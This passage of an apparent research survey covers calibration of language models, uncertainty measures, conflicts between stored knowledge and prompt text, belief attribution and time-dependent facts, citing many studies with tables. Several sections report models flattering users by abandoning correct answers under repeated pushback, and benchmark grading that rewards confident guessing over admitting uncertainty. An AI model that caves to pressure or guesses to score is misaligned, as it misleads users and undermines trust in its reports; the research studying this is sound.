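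The two biographies of Niels Cavalli, like Krestnikov's mathematics problems, don't indicate their source. Patching experiments on such texts therefore can't show whether a network links each claim to the circumstances in which it holds.

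## Calibration and what confidence says about disputed claims

If a model retains two answers to a question, it gives each some probability. Researchers often treat these probabilities as the model's confidence and compare them with how often the model is right. This comparison is hard to interpret for disputed claims because the same probability can have several causes.

### Measuring calibration

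A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that this is a minimal requirement. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain for the year every day meets it, but doesn't help anyone plan for a particular day.

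Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports the results of 500 questions for a model trained to state its confidence as a number:

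| Confidence bin | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 22 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 97 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 137 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 182 | 0.60 | 0.376 | 0.224 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 57 | 0.90 | 0.779 | 0.121 |

The calculation is

(97 × 0.034 + 137 × 0.060 + 182 × 0.224 + 57 × 0.121) / 500 ≈ 0.12

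More than two-thirds of this error comes from the questions where the model stated 0.6 confidence but was right only 38% of the time.

A low ECE doesn't show that a model knows anything. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a model that was always wrong but had an ECE of 0.005, because its confidence was always close to zero. An accurate model can also be poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 recent models and found that the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Five of the 15 scored worse than someone who guesses among four options and always states a confidence of 25%.

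### Where confidence figures come from

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, but this depends on wording. If a model gives 0.4 to "Paris" and 0.3 to "It's Paris", the claim has a probability of 0.7, which is higher than the probability of either wording.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checking how much the answers agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced one such method, semantic entropy, in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in 2024. It groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. In a simple version that only counts answers, the entropy is zero if all ten samples mean Paris and 0.88 bits if seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon.

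The third measure is the confidence that the model states in its reply, as a number or in words. *Language models (mostly) know what they know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave an early and fairly optimistic account of such self-assessment. In more recent tests, answers worded more confidently tended to be correct more often. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that a Qwen model was right in 79.9% of answers with words such as "certainly", 41.7% with "likely" and 28.3% with "possibly". But two-thirds of its answers contained no such word.

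A model can also use "probably" at the right rate and still reason incorrectly from it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracies on "yes" questions and "no" questions. Only nine models beat chance, mostly because the others favoured one answer regardless of the logic.

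Training after pretraining can change how well confidence matches accuracy. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's 2023 charts, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce. Developers can counteract this by rewarding calibration directly. In *SAVOR* (2026), removing such a reward from the training of an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.085 to 0.268 and left accuracy largely unchanged.

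### What a 70/30 split can mean

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. This split could have at least three causes, illustrated here with invented figures.

A model may divide its probability between answers because its training text lacks the answer, because its sources disagree, or because the answer depends on an unstated condition. In the first case, the training text might contain no record of when a certain village church was built, and the model gives the highest probability to the 12th century because most churches in the region date from then. In the second, 70% of the relevant texts might recommend fasting for patients with diabetes and 30% advise against it. In the third, a model asked what number to call for an ambulance might divide its probability between 911 and 999 because the question doesn't indicate whether the user is in the United States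 or Britain.

In the church case, the model should look up the answer or admit that it doesn't know. In the fasting case, it should describe the dispute, and in the third case, it should ask which country the user is in. But the entropy is 0.88 bits in all three cases, so neither the probability nor the entropy shows which reply is suitable.

Changing the prompt can reveal more. If the user adds "in London", the probability of 999 should rise to nearly 1. In information theory, the total uncertainty about an answer has two parts:

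H(answer) = I(answer; condition) + H(answer | condition)

The first part is the uncertainty that would disappear once the condition was known, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain. In the ambulance example, all 0.88 bits are in the first part. In the church example, they are all in the second, because the country and every other condition the user might specify are already fixed.

The fasting question can look just like the ambulance question in this calculation. If a prompt identifies the writer as a supporter of fasting, the model can predict the writer's answer with near certainty, but it is still uncertain whether fasting helps. To tell a dispute from a missing condition, a researcher has to know whether the added information changes which answer is true or only who is giving it.

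The standard terms don't capture this distinction well. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the model's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty as variability in the task or data, such as an ambiguous question. A dispute has features of both, because the texts vary and better evidence could settle it.

### Tests that separate the causes

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. The researchers tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1.

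To score a measure, they discarded the answers it rated least certain and checked how much the accuracy of the rest improved. A score of 1 means that the measure ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than discarding answers at random. These are averages over the five models:

| Measure | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions together |
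|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 uncertainty measures did worse when uncertainty had causes other than ignorance. Uncertainty looks too high when a question has several right answers. For example, a model that knows four equally good answers may give each a probability of 0.25, and repeated samples will differ although all of them are right. Ambiguous questions make uncertainty look too low, because models usually pick one interpretation and answer it consistently. They almost never asked for clarification.

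Stated confidence varied most between models. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.855 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.427. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which may be better at noticing that a question is incomplete.

Other studies agree that these causes interfere with uncertainty measures, but disagree about which interferes most. In *MAQA* (2024), questions with several right answers lowered performance much more than ambiguous ones. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that methods that work well on unambiguous questions perform close to chance on ambiguous ones.

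One remedy is to detect ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous, then uses that prediction to interpret the uncertainty score. One of its ambiguous questions has two valid answers, 256 for the total number of levels and 21 for the number before the difficulty stops rising. The classifier improved error prediction on both clear and ambiguous questions, even for models finetuned to represent several plausible answers.

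None of these tests includes a category for questions on which sources disagree. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. Three small models graded work that humans had also graded, and all three stated lower confidence when the humans disagreed. Claude Haiku's average fell from 0.909 to 0.833, but Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. Graders may disagree just because the work is difficult to grade, so the lower confidence doesn't show that the models represent a dispute.

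### Calibration to text and to the world

Pretraining only rewards predicting text, so a model can match its corpus exactly and still be 70% confident of a falsehood. This happens if 70% of the texts that mention a general's death give the same wrong year and nothing in their wording distinguishes them from the others. More training on the same corpus wouldn't correct the error.

Calibration can mean two things. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur at about that rate in natural language. Users usually care about calibration to the world, where 70% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are true.

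A single false answer with a confidence of 0.7 doesn't violate either definition. Suppose texts are split 70/30 on each of 100 questions, and a model's confidence matches the split each time. If the more common answer is right for 70 of the questions, the model is also calibrated to the world, although 30 of its preferred answers are false. If the questions concern popular misconceptions and the common answer is right for only 50, the same model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration on exam questions, most of which have undisputed answers, is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is reliable on disputed ones.

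Agreement among samples has the same limitation, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Comparing several models may help. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by an ordinary measure. Other models disagreed with the wrong answers in this group more than with the right ones. This check would probably miss mistakes common enough for all the models to have learned them.

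### The hallucination bound

A model can also be calibrated to text and produce falsehoods when its corpus contains no errors or disputes. Kalai and Vempala prove this for arbitrary facts, which follow no rule that a model could learn, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some of these facts appear only once in the training text. The proportion that do is an estimate, known as the Good–Turing estimate, of how much new text will report facts missing from the training text. If half of all posts about lunch report something mentioned nowhere else, about half of future posts will report a lunch that the model has never encountered.
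2. A model calibrated to text must therefore give about half of its probability for such posts to lunches it hasn't encountered.
3. There are vastly more false claims of this kind than true ones, and the model has no way to tell them apart.
4. About half of the lunches it generates will therefore be false.

The formal result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

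where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the corpus is large and false claims greatly outnumber true ones.

The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that each document has at most one fact, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that no unseen claim is much more likely than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without such an assumption about probabilities, one error term grows with the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out. The result also doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of well-known books, so a model's errors on those must have another cause.

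Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound comes close to this figure only when the corpus is very large. By their formula, the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

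These bounds apply only to models that are calibrated to text. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues also leave errors in the corpus out of their formal analysis, although they expect such errors to cause more hallucinations. Their bound therefore does not estimate how often a model will repeat the wrong side of a dispute.

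### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why models still guess after further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, it scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. This grading also gives no credit for asking what a question means, which may be one reason the models in Goloburda and colleagues' study almost never asked.

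Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. If the target is 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and a model with a 70/30 split gains 0.4 points on average by answering. If the target is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper misprints this as two), and the model would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain.

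This would discourage blind guessing, but it wouldn't help a model distinguish ignorance from a dispute. On the question about fasting, describing the disagreement is a better answer than "I don't know", but a scheme that accepts only one right answer can't reward it.

The explanation is also largely theoretical. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive to guess, but don't separate the two by experiment.

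### Updating on a source of declared reliability

When a prompt describes how reliable a source is, Bayes' rule determines exactly how much the source's claim should change a model's confidence. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compares this amount with the behaviour of two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The models were given multiple-choice questions with four options and told that a predictor with a stated accuracy r had chosen one of the options. When the predictor is wrong, it picks one of the three incorrect options at random.

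If option B is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If B is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. The odds of B should therefore be multiplied by 3r/(1 − r), which adds

log(3r / (1 − r))

to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A predictor with 75% accuracy should multiply the odds by nine, raising an answer from 30% to about 79%. One with 25% accuracy does no better than chance, so its choice should change nothing.

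For each model, Guo and colleagues used 200 questions and took hundreds of answers to each to estimate the probabilities with and without the hint. They chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was right. These are the average changes in its log-odds:

| Declared accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
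| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +1.95 | +4.31 |

With the uninformative 25% predictor, Gemma chose the suggested option 72% of the time and Qwen 85%, compared with about 49% for both without a hint. The models also reacted too little to a nearly perfect predictor. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds should rise by 5.89 as the declared accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, but they rose by only 0.40 for Gemma and 1.46 for Qwen.

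A failure to work out that 25% is chance level can't explain all of this, because an option chosen by a predictor that is never right is clearly wrong. The models can move away from an option when they don't have to infer that it is wrong. When a professor "thinks the answer is not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

Descriptions in words had more effect than percentages, but they did not cancel the hints' influence. A hint from a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about 0.44 in both models, compared with more than 2 for a hint from the user's dog. When the hint appeared in an excerpt from a web page, a warning not to rely on the excerpt reduced the hint's effect by 1.0 to 2.0, but the effect remained positive.

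One possible cause is training that rewards agreement. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial questions with one informative and one uninformative source, and rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow the uninformative source too, though less than the informative one. They don't claim that this explains the behavior of Qwen and Gemma, whose training records they lacked. They tested only multiple-choice questions and small models, because taking hundreds of answers per question from a large model would have cost too much.

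The result means that merely mentioning one side of a disputed claim in a prompt can raise a model's confidence in that side without adding evidence. A researcher who asks "Is it true that fasting helps?" may therefore measure a different confidence level from one who asks the model to choose between two claims.

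## Conflicting claims and reported beliefs in the prompt

Guo and colleagues found that a single hint can move a small model towards an answer even when the prompt describes the source as useless. Real prompts often contain much more than a hint. A user may paste in articles that contradict each other, or mention what a friend believes. To reply well, a model must notice that the claims conflict, keep track of who makes each one, and decide what to accept. A model can have one of these skills and lack the others, and most tests measure only one.

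### Memory against the prompt

The standard test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no supporting text, and keep the question only if the model answers it correctly.
2. Ask again with a text that supports a different answer.
3. Count how often the model gives its original answer and how often it gives the one in the text.

Researchers often summarise the counts with the memorisation ratio:

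ratio = original answers / (original answers + answers from the text)

Suppose a model gives its original answer to 30 questions, the text's answer to 50, and something else to 20. The ratio is 30/80, or 0.375, which excludes the last 20 questions. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio is ambiguous, because the model may have given up what it knew or may never have known the answer. This is why the first step matters.

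In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answer a question and replaced only the answer. Their models often gave the original answer anyway, especially when it was a date or another number. When a number was replaced with text, such as a name where a year should be, at least 83% of the answers were the original one, though few human readers would trust such a passage. The models rarely gave the original answer to questions unlike those in their training data.

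*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that chat models usually adopted a wrong answer when the prompt contained a whole passage supporting it, written by a language model. But when the prompt also contained a passage that agreed with a chat model's own memory, the model tended to favour that passage.

The difference in design can explain much of the disagreement. If someone changes "Paris" to "Lyon" in a paragraph that also mentions the Louvre, the rest of the paragraph still supports Paris, whereas a newly written passage can leave out such evidence. The two groups also tested different kinds of model, so the results don't show that models became more likely to follow the prompt between 2021 and 2023. Even the older type of model mostly followed its sources when they all agreed. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), the rate of memorised answers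 fell to between 2% and 15% once the researchers had altered every document.

### Contradictory medical documents

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, tested what models decide when the prompt itself contains both sides. Their dataset has 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Each of its 920 items combines one of these questions with two documents, one for each answer, and the researchers used scientific studies to establish which answer is correct. The documents average 2,347 words. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

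| Model | No document | Correct document only | Incorrect document only | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

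The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would score higher than Llama 3.1 8B did whenever it was given both documents. The smallest model answered "yes" to almost every item when given a document. Meditron3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B finetuned on medical text, made much better use of correct documents and was less affected by incorrect ones.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better when it had both the correct document and the incorrect one, so it could often tell which was correct. But with the same evidence, its accuracy was 13.4 points higher when the correct document came first. Some other models did slightly better when the correct document came last.

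The column for incorrect documents is harder to interpret. The prompt told models to answer from the documents provided, so a model that gave the wrong answer was also following its instructions. The models also could not reply that the evidence was mixed. The study used to settle the coffee question concludes only that caffeine "might promote" weight loss, and a good doctor would probably pass on that uncertainty.

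### Whether a reply admits the conflict

A model has room to describe a disagreement in a longer reply. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure whether it does. Earlier measures typically count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so a one-sided reply to a disputed question can get a perfect score.

To compute the new score, a language model splits the reply into short claims. It then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two figures follow from these labels:

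- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number of supporting and contradicting documents, averaged over all claims.

Suppose a reply makes three claims and has four relevant documents. The documents split 2–2 on one claim and 3–1 on another, and all four support the last. The count score is 2/3, or 0.67, and the ratio score is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.25. Lower scores are better.

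A model can lower its score by qualifying a claim, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. If some documents recommend vaccination for everyone and others warn about severe allergies, "everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with the second group, but both groups support "most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not." The count score also misses claims that every document contradicts, because a claim with no supporters doesn't count as a conflict.

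The method correctly labelled whether a claim had conflicting evidence for 93.5% of 2,293 test items. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of the errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the test data.

They then asked GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B to write short reports on 100 disputed topics from contradictory web pages. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in these reports had evidence on both sides. A brief instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this share by less than two percentage points. More detailed rules, which also required the models to name their sources, did no better overall and raised Qwen's share from 54% to 56%.

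Liu and colleagues suspect that the score is partly responsible. If a report states that one site recommends a treatment and another advises against it, the program may split the sentence into two claims, each supporting only one side. A report that attributes its claims carefully can therefore score worse than one that blends them into a vague compromise, so we can't safely conclude that half of the claims in these reports ignored the conflict.

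The labels can also help a model correct its answers. Liu and colleagues gave four models search results for TruthfulQA questions, told them which of their claims had conflicting evidence, and had them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked it to be careful with the evidence. The other three models gained 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points over their first answers.

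In one case, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal. After detecting the conflict, it counted documents and switched to the wrong answer because several stated that chewing gum was against the law. This resembles the flagged adoption that Luo and colleagues described.

### Nineteen ways to express a claim

People rarely state claims as baldly as they are stated in most tests. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) kept each false claim the same and varied only how the user expressed it. They combined 3,462 facts with 19 types of expression to produce 65,778 prompts.

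After a sentence such as "The capital of France is London", the researchers asked the model whether Paris is the capital and, separately, whether London is. They counted the model as following the user only if it answered "no" about Paris and "yes" about London, and as keeping to its memory if it answered the reverse. They ignored all other combinations and left out facts that a model got wrong without the user's sentence.

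Averaged over 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, some expressions ranked higher than chance would explain:

- speech of the kind adults use with children
- commands, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France"
- formal language
- appeals to authority
- suppositions
- emotional appeals

Counterfactuals, questions, reports of another person's belief, and weak wording such as "might be" ranked lower. The rankings don't show how much each expression changed the models' answers.

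Some of these differences are defensible. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is poor evidence about France, so the model should give it little weight. A counterfactual such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert the claim. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", a "yes" to the question about London may only mean that the model is answering under that supposition. The effect of commands such as "remember that" is harder to defend, because they add no evidence.

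Larger Gemma and Llama models followed the user less often than smaller ones, and most finetuned models did so less often than their pretrained versions. One exception was Qwen3 8B, which followed the user 18.1 points more after finetuning. Du and colleagues suggest that finetuning makes models attend more to instructions in the prompt, but that would seem to make them follow the user more often.

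### "I believe that p"

Reporting that someone believes a claim is different from asserting the claim. If a user says, falsely, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model should correct the error. The sentence "She believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" can still be true, and a model summarising her views should include that belief. "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be a hedged way of asserting the claim, in which case a correction is helpful. But if the user then asks what they believe, the correct answer is that they believe Sydney is the capital.

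*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Its test set, KaBLE, puts 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, into 13 question templates. One template has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", and another attributes the belief to a third person, such as Mary. When p was false, the 15 models confirmed the user's own belief only 54.4% of the time, compared with about 80.7% for a third person's belief.

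Suzgun and colleagues later extended the study to 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the journal version, separates models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 from GPT-4o and later ones. The newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, versus 38.6% for the older models. For third-person beliefs, the difference between false and true beliefs was 1.6% in newer models and 15.5% in older ones.

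The newer models also identified true and false statements with about 91% accuracy, so a lack of factual knowledge is not the main problem. They can evidently attribute a false belief to Mary. The difference likely arises because developers train chatbots to correct users, and when the false belief is Mary's, the user has not made a mistake.

The wording of the test strongly affects the result. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions and tested ten open models. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

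The gap for "vaguely remember" may have a linguistic cause. In ordinary English, people can remember only what happened, so answering "no" when the claim is false is partly defensible. This doesn't explain the 49-point gap for "am certain".

Nguyen and Salim attribute most of the errors to task confusion, in which the model checks whether p is true instead of answering the question about the user. On false claims, answers whose written reasoning checked the facts were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether checking causes the errors, they added an instruction about it to the prompt. These are the percentages of false-claim questions that the models answered correctly:

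| Expression | No added instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt therefore recovers much of the missing accuracy, so KaBLE's low scores understate what models can do, though they may still describe what models do by default. The correct answer in this template is always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. People also rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

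Models also default to facts in a simpler experiment. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a short text states both the colour a character believes an object to be and its real colour. When the question mentions neither belief nor reality, the models answer with the real colour.

### Asserting, reading aloud and believing

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the words from a page.

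In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether sentences make sense when the speaker states a claim and then says she doesn't believe it. Like people, the models generally accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than contradictions. In another version, a pupil reads the claim from a worksheet before saying she doesn't believe it. This raised acceptance by 53 points when the models reasoned in writing first and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of ordinary coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively, so most models responded to whether the pupil was asserting the claim or reading it out.

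The models may have learned this from philosophy texts. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also described a speaker who has evidence for p but believes the opposite, and asked the models what she could say. The models predicted that she would deny p. Yet when given Moore's kind of sentence and asked to choose who might have said it, they included this speaker. The models seem to apply a rule about the sentence without consistently working out what the speaker believes.

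### Pushback and recovery

A user who keeps insisting on a false claim can make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens after the model gives in. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then pushed for a specific wrong answer over up to four turns, ending with an appeal to authority. As soon as the model gave in, they saved the conversation and continued it from that point in several different ways.

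| Model | Gave in | Then correct in the same conversation | Then correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |

Llama and the DeepSeek model gave in about equally often, but only Llama kept getting the question wrong. A test that stopped at the first wrong answer would not have shown this difference. The comparison is rough because each model had its own set of questions and the final question was worded differently in the old and new conversations.

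Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with an identical final question. Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full conversation in its prompt, and 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. They found no reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in this version.

The models also gave the false answer less often when the conversation history presented the false claims as unverified quotations (13 of 167 cases) than when it presented them as confident assertions (70 of 167). Calling the quotations unverified also serves as a warning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of quotation. In Slocum and colleagues' finetuning experiments, by contrast, warnings on documents did little to stop models from learning plausible claims.

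How often a model gives in to pressure depends heavily on the script used to apply it. With 12 other ways of applying pressure in a single turn, models gave in 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average than with the standard wording. A figure such as 95.8% therefore reflects both the model and the script.

Resisting every correction would be no better. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that makes a model answer again in new conversations whenever it changes its answer. The rule removed the few remaining false answers (2 in 200). But in a separate test where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because a new conversation discards good evidence along with bad.

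### Questions containing "not"

Users and documents also contradict claims by denying them, and models often handle negation unreliably. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the models answered the first question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

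When the answer did change, the new answer was nearly always in the right category, such as another city. The open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues trace this to how the network processes "not", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured alternative such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still outputs it.

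Failures to process negation complicate tests that set a model's memory against its prompt. A model that answers "Madrid" after reading that Madrid is not the capital may be rejecting the text, or it may have failed to process the denial. But the questions in this study are unusual, and a model might reasonably treat "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typing error. The failure rates may not apply to plain denials, which did influence the models in Guo and colleagues' tests.

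### What the answers reveal about stored claims

A conversation does not change a model's weights. A model that changes a correct answer under pressure from a user therefore still has whatever it learned in training, and a new conversation starts from the same state as the first. A return to the correct answer in the new conversation is expected, so it adds little evidence about how the model stores knowledge. Dutta and colleagues state that their method does not examine how a model stores knowledge.

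Researchers also learn little about a model's weights when it adopts a false answer from the prompt. The model can copy the answer even if the claim is new to it, and the memorisation ratio can't distinguish a weak memory from a strong one that the model doesn't use. Asking the question without the added text shows which answer the model gives to that wording, but not whether it has also stored a competing answer. Testing for one requires many wordings or the internal methods described earlier.

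The choice of false answers is another limitation. Du and colleagues picked them at random from answers of the same type, and few web pages claim that London is the capital of France. For a disputed claim, the prompt may instead strengthen an answer that the model has already learned. Comparing two wrong capitals for Australia might reveal this. Many people think the capital is Sydney and hardly anyone thinks it is Perth, so if the model has learned that misconception, a text that names Sydney as the capital should be more persuasive than one that names Perth.

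But Sydney is also the larger and more famous city, and that alone could make a model more likely to answer "Sydney". A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same corpus, with the rival claim added to only one copy's training data, and give both the same prompt. If the copy trained on the rival claim followed the prompt more readily, the difference would have to come from what it had stored.

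## Claims that hold only at a time, in a place or in a language

Some contradictory claims in training text are all correct because each holds at a different date or in a different country. Researchers can test what a model has stored about such claims by adding the missing date or country to the question. If adding today's date corrects an outdated answer, the model has linked the newer claim to the later date. If the date makes no difference, the model may have lost that link or never learned the newer claim.

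### Training with and without dates

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues introduced TempLAMA, an early test with 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, the right answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The team continued training T5 on news from 2010 to 2018, giving one version only the text and another the text with a prefix such as "year: 2014".

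On queries about 2010 to 2018, the undated version had an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, of 28.1, and the dated version had 29.6. This gain is small given that the undated version was not told the year during testing either, so it had to give the same answer for every year. On queries about 2019 and 2020, after the training text ended, the undated version scored 19.8 and the dated version 22.2.

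Compared with models trained on a single year, the undated version did worse on facts that held for less than five years and better on longer-lasting ones. Where it was wrong and the dated version was right, it often gave the answer most prominent over the whole period, so without dates it seems to have defaulted to the most frequent answer rather than the latest.

*TiMoE* (2025) combines models trained on different periods and switches off those trained on text written after the question's date. It reports about 3% higher accuracy than general models of similar size, with fewer outdated answers.

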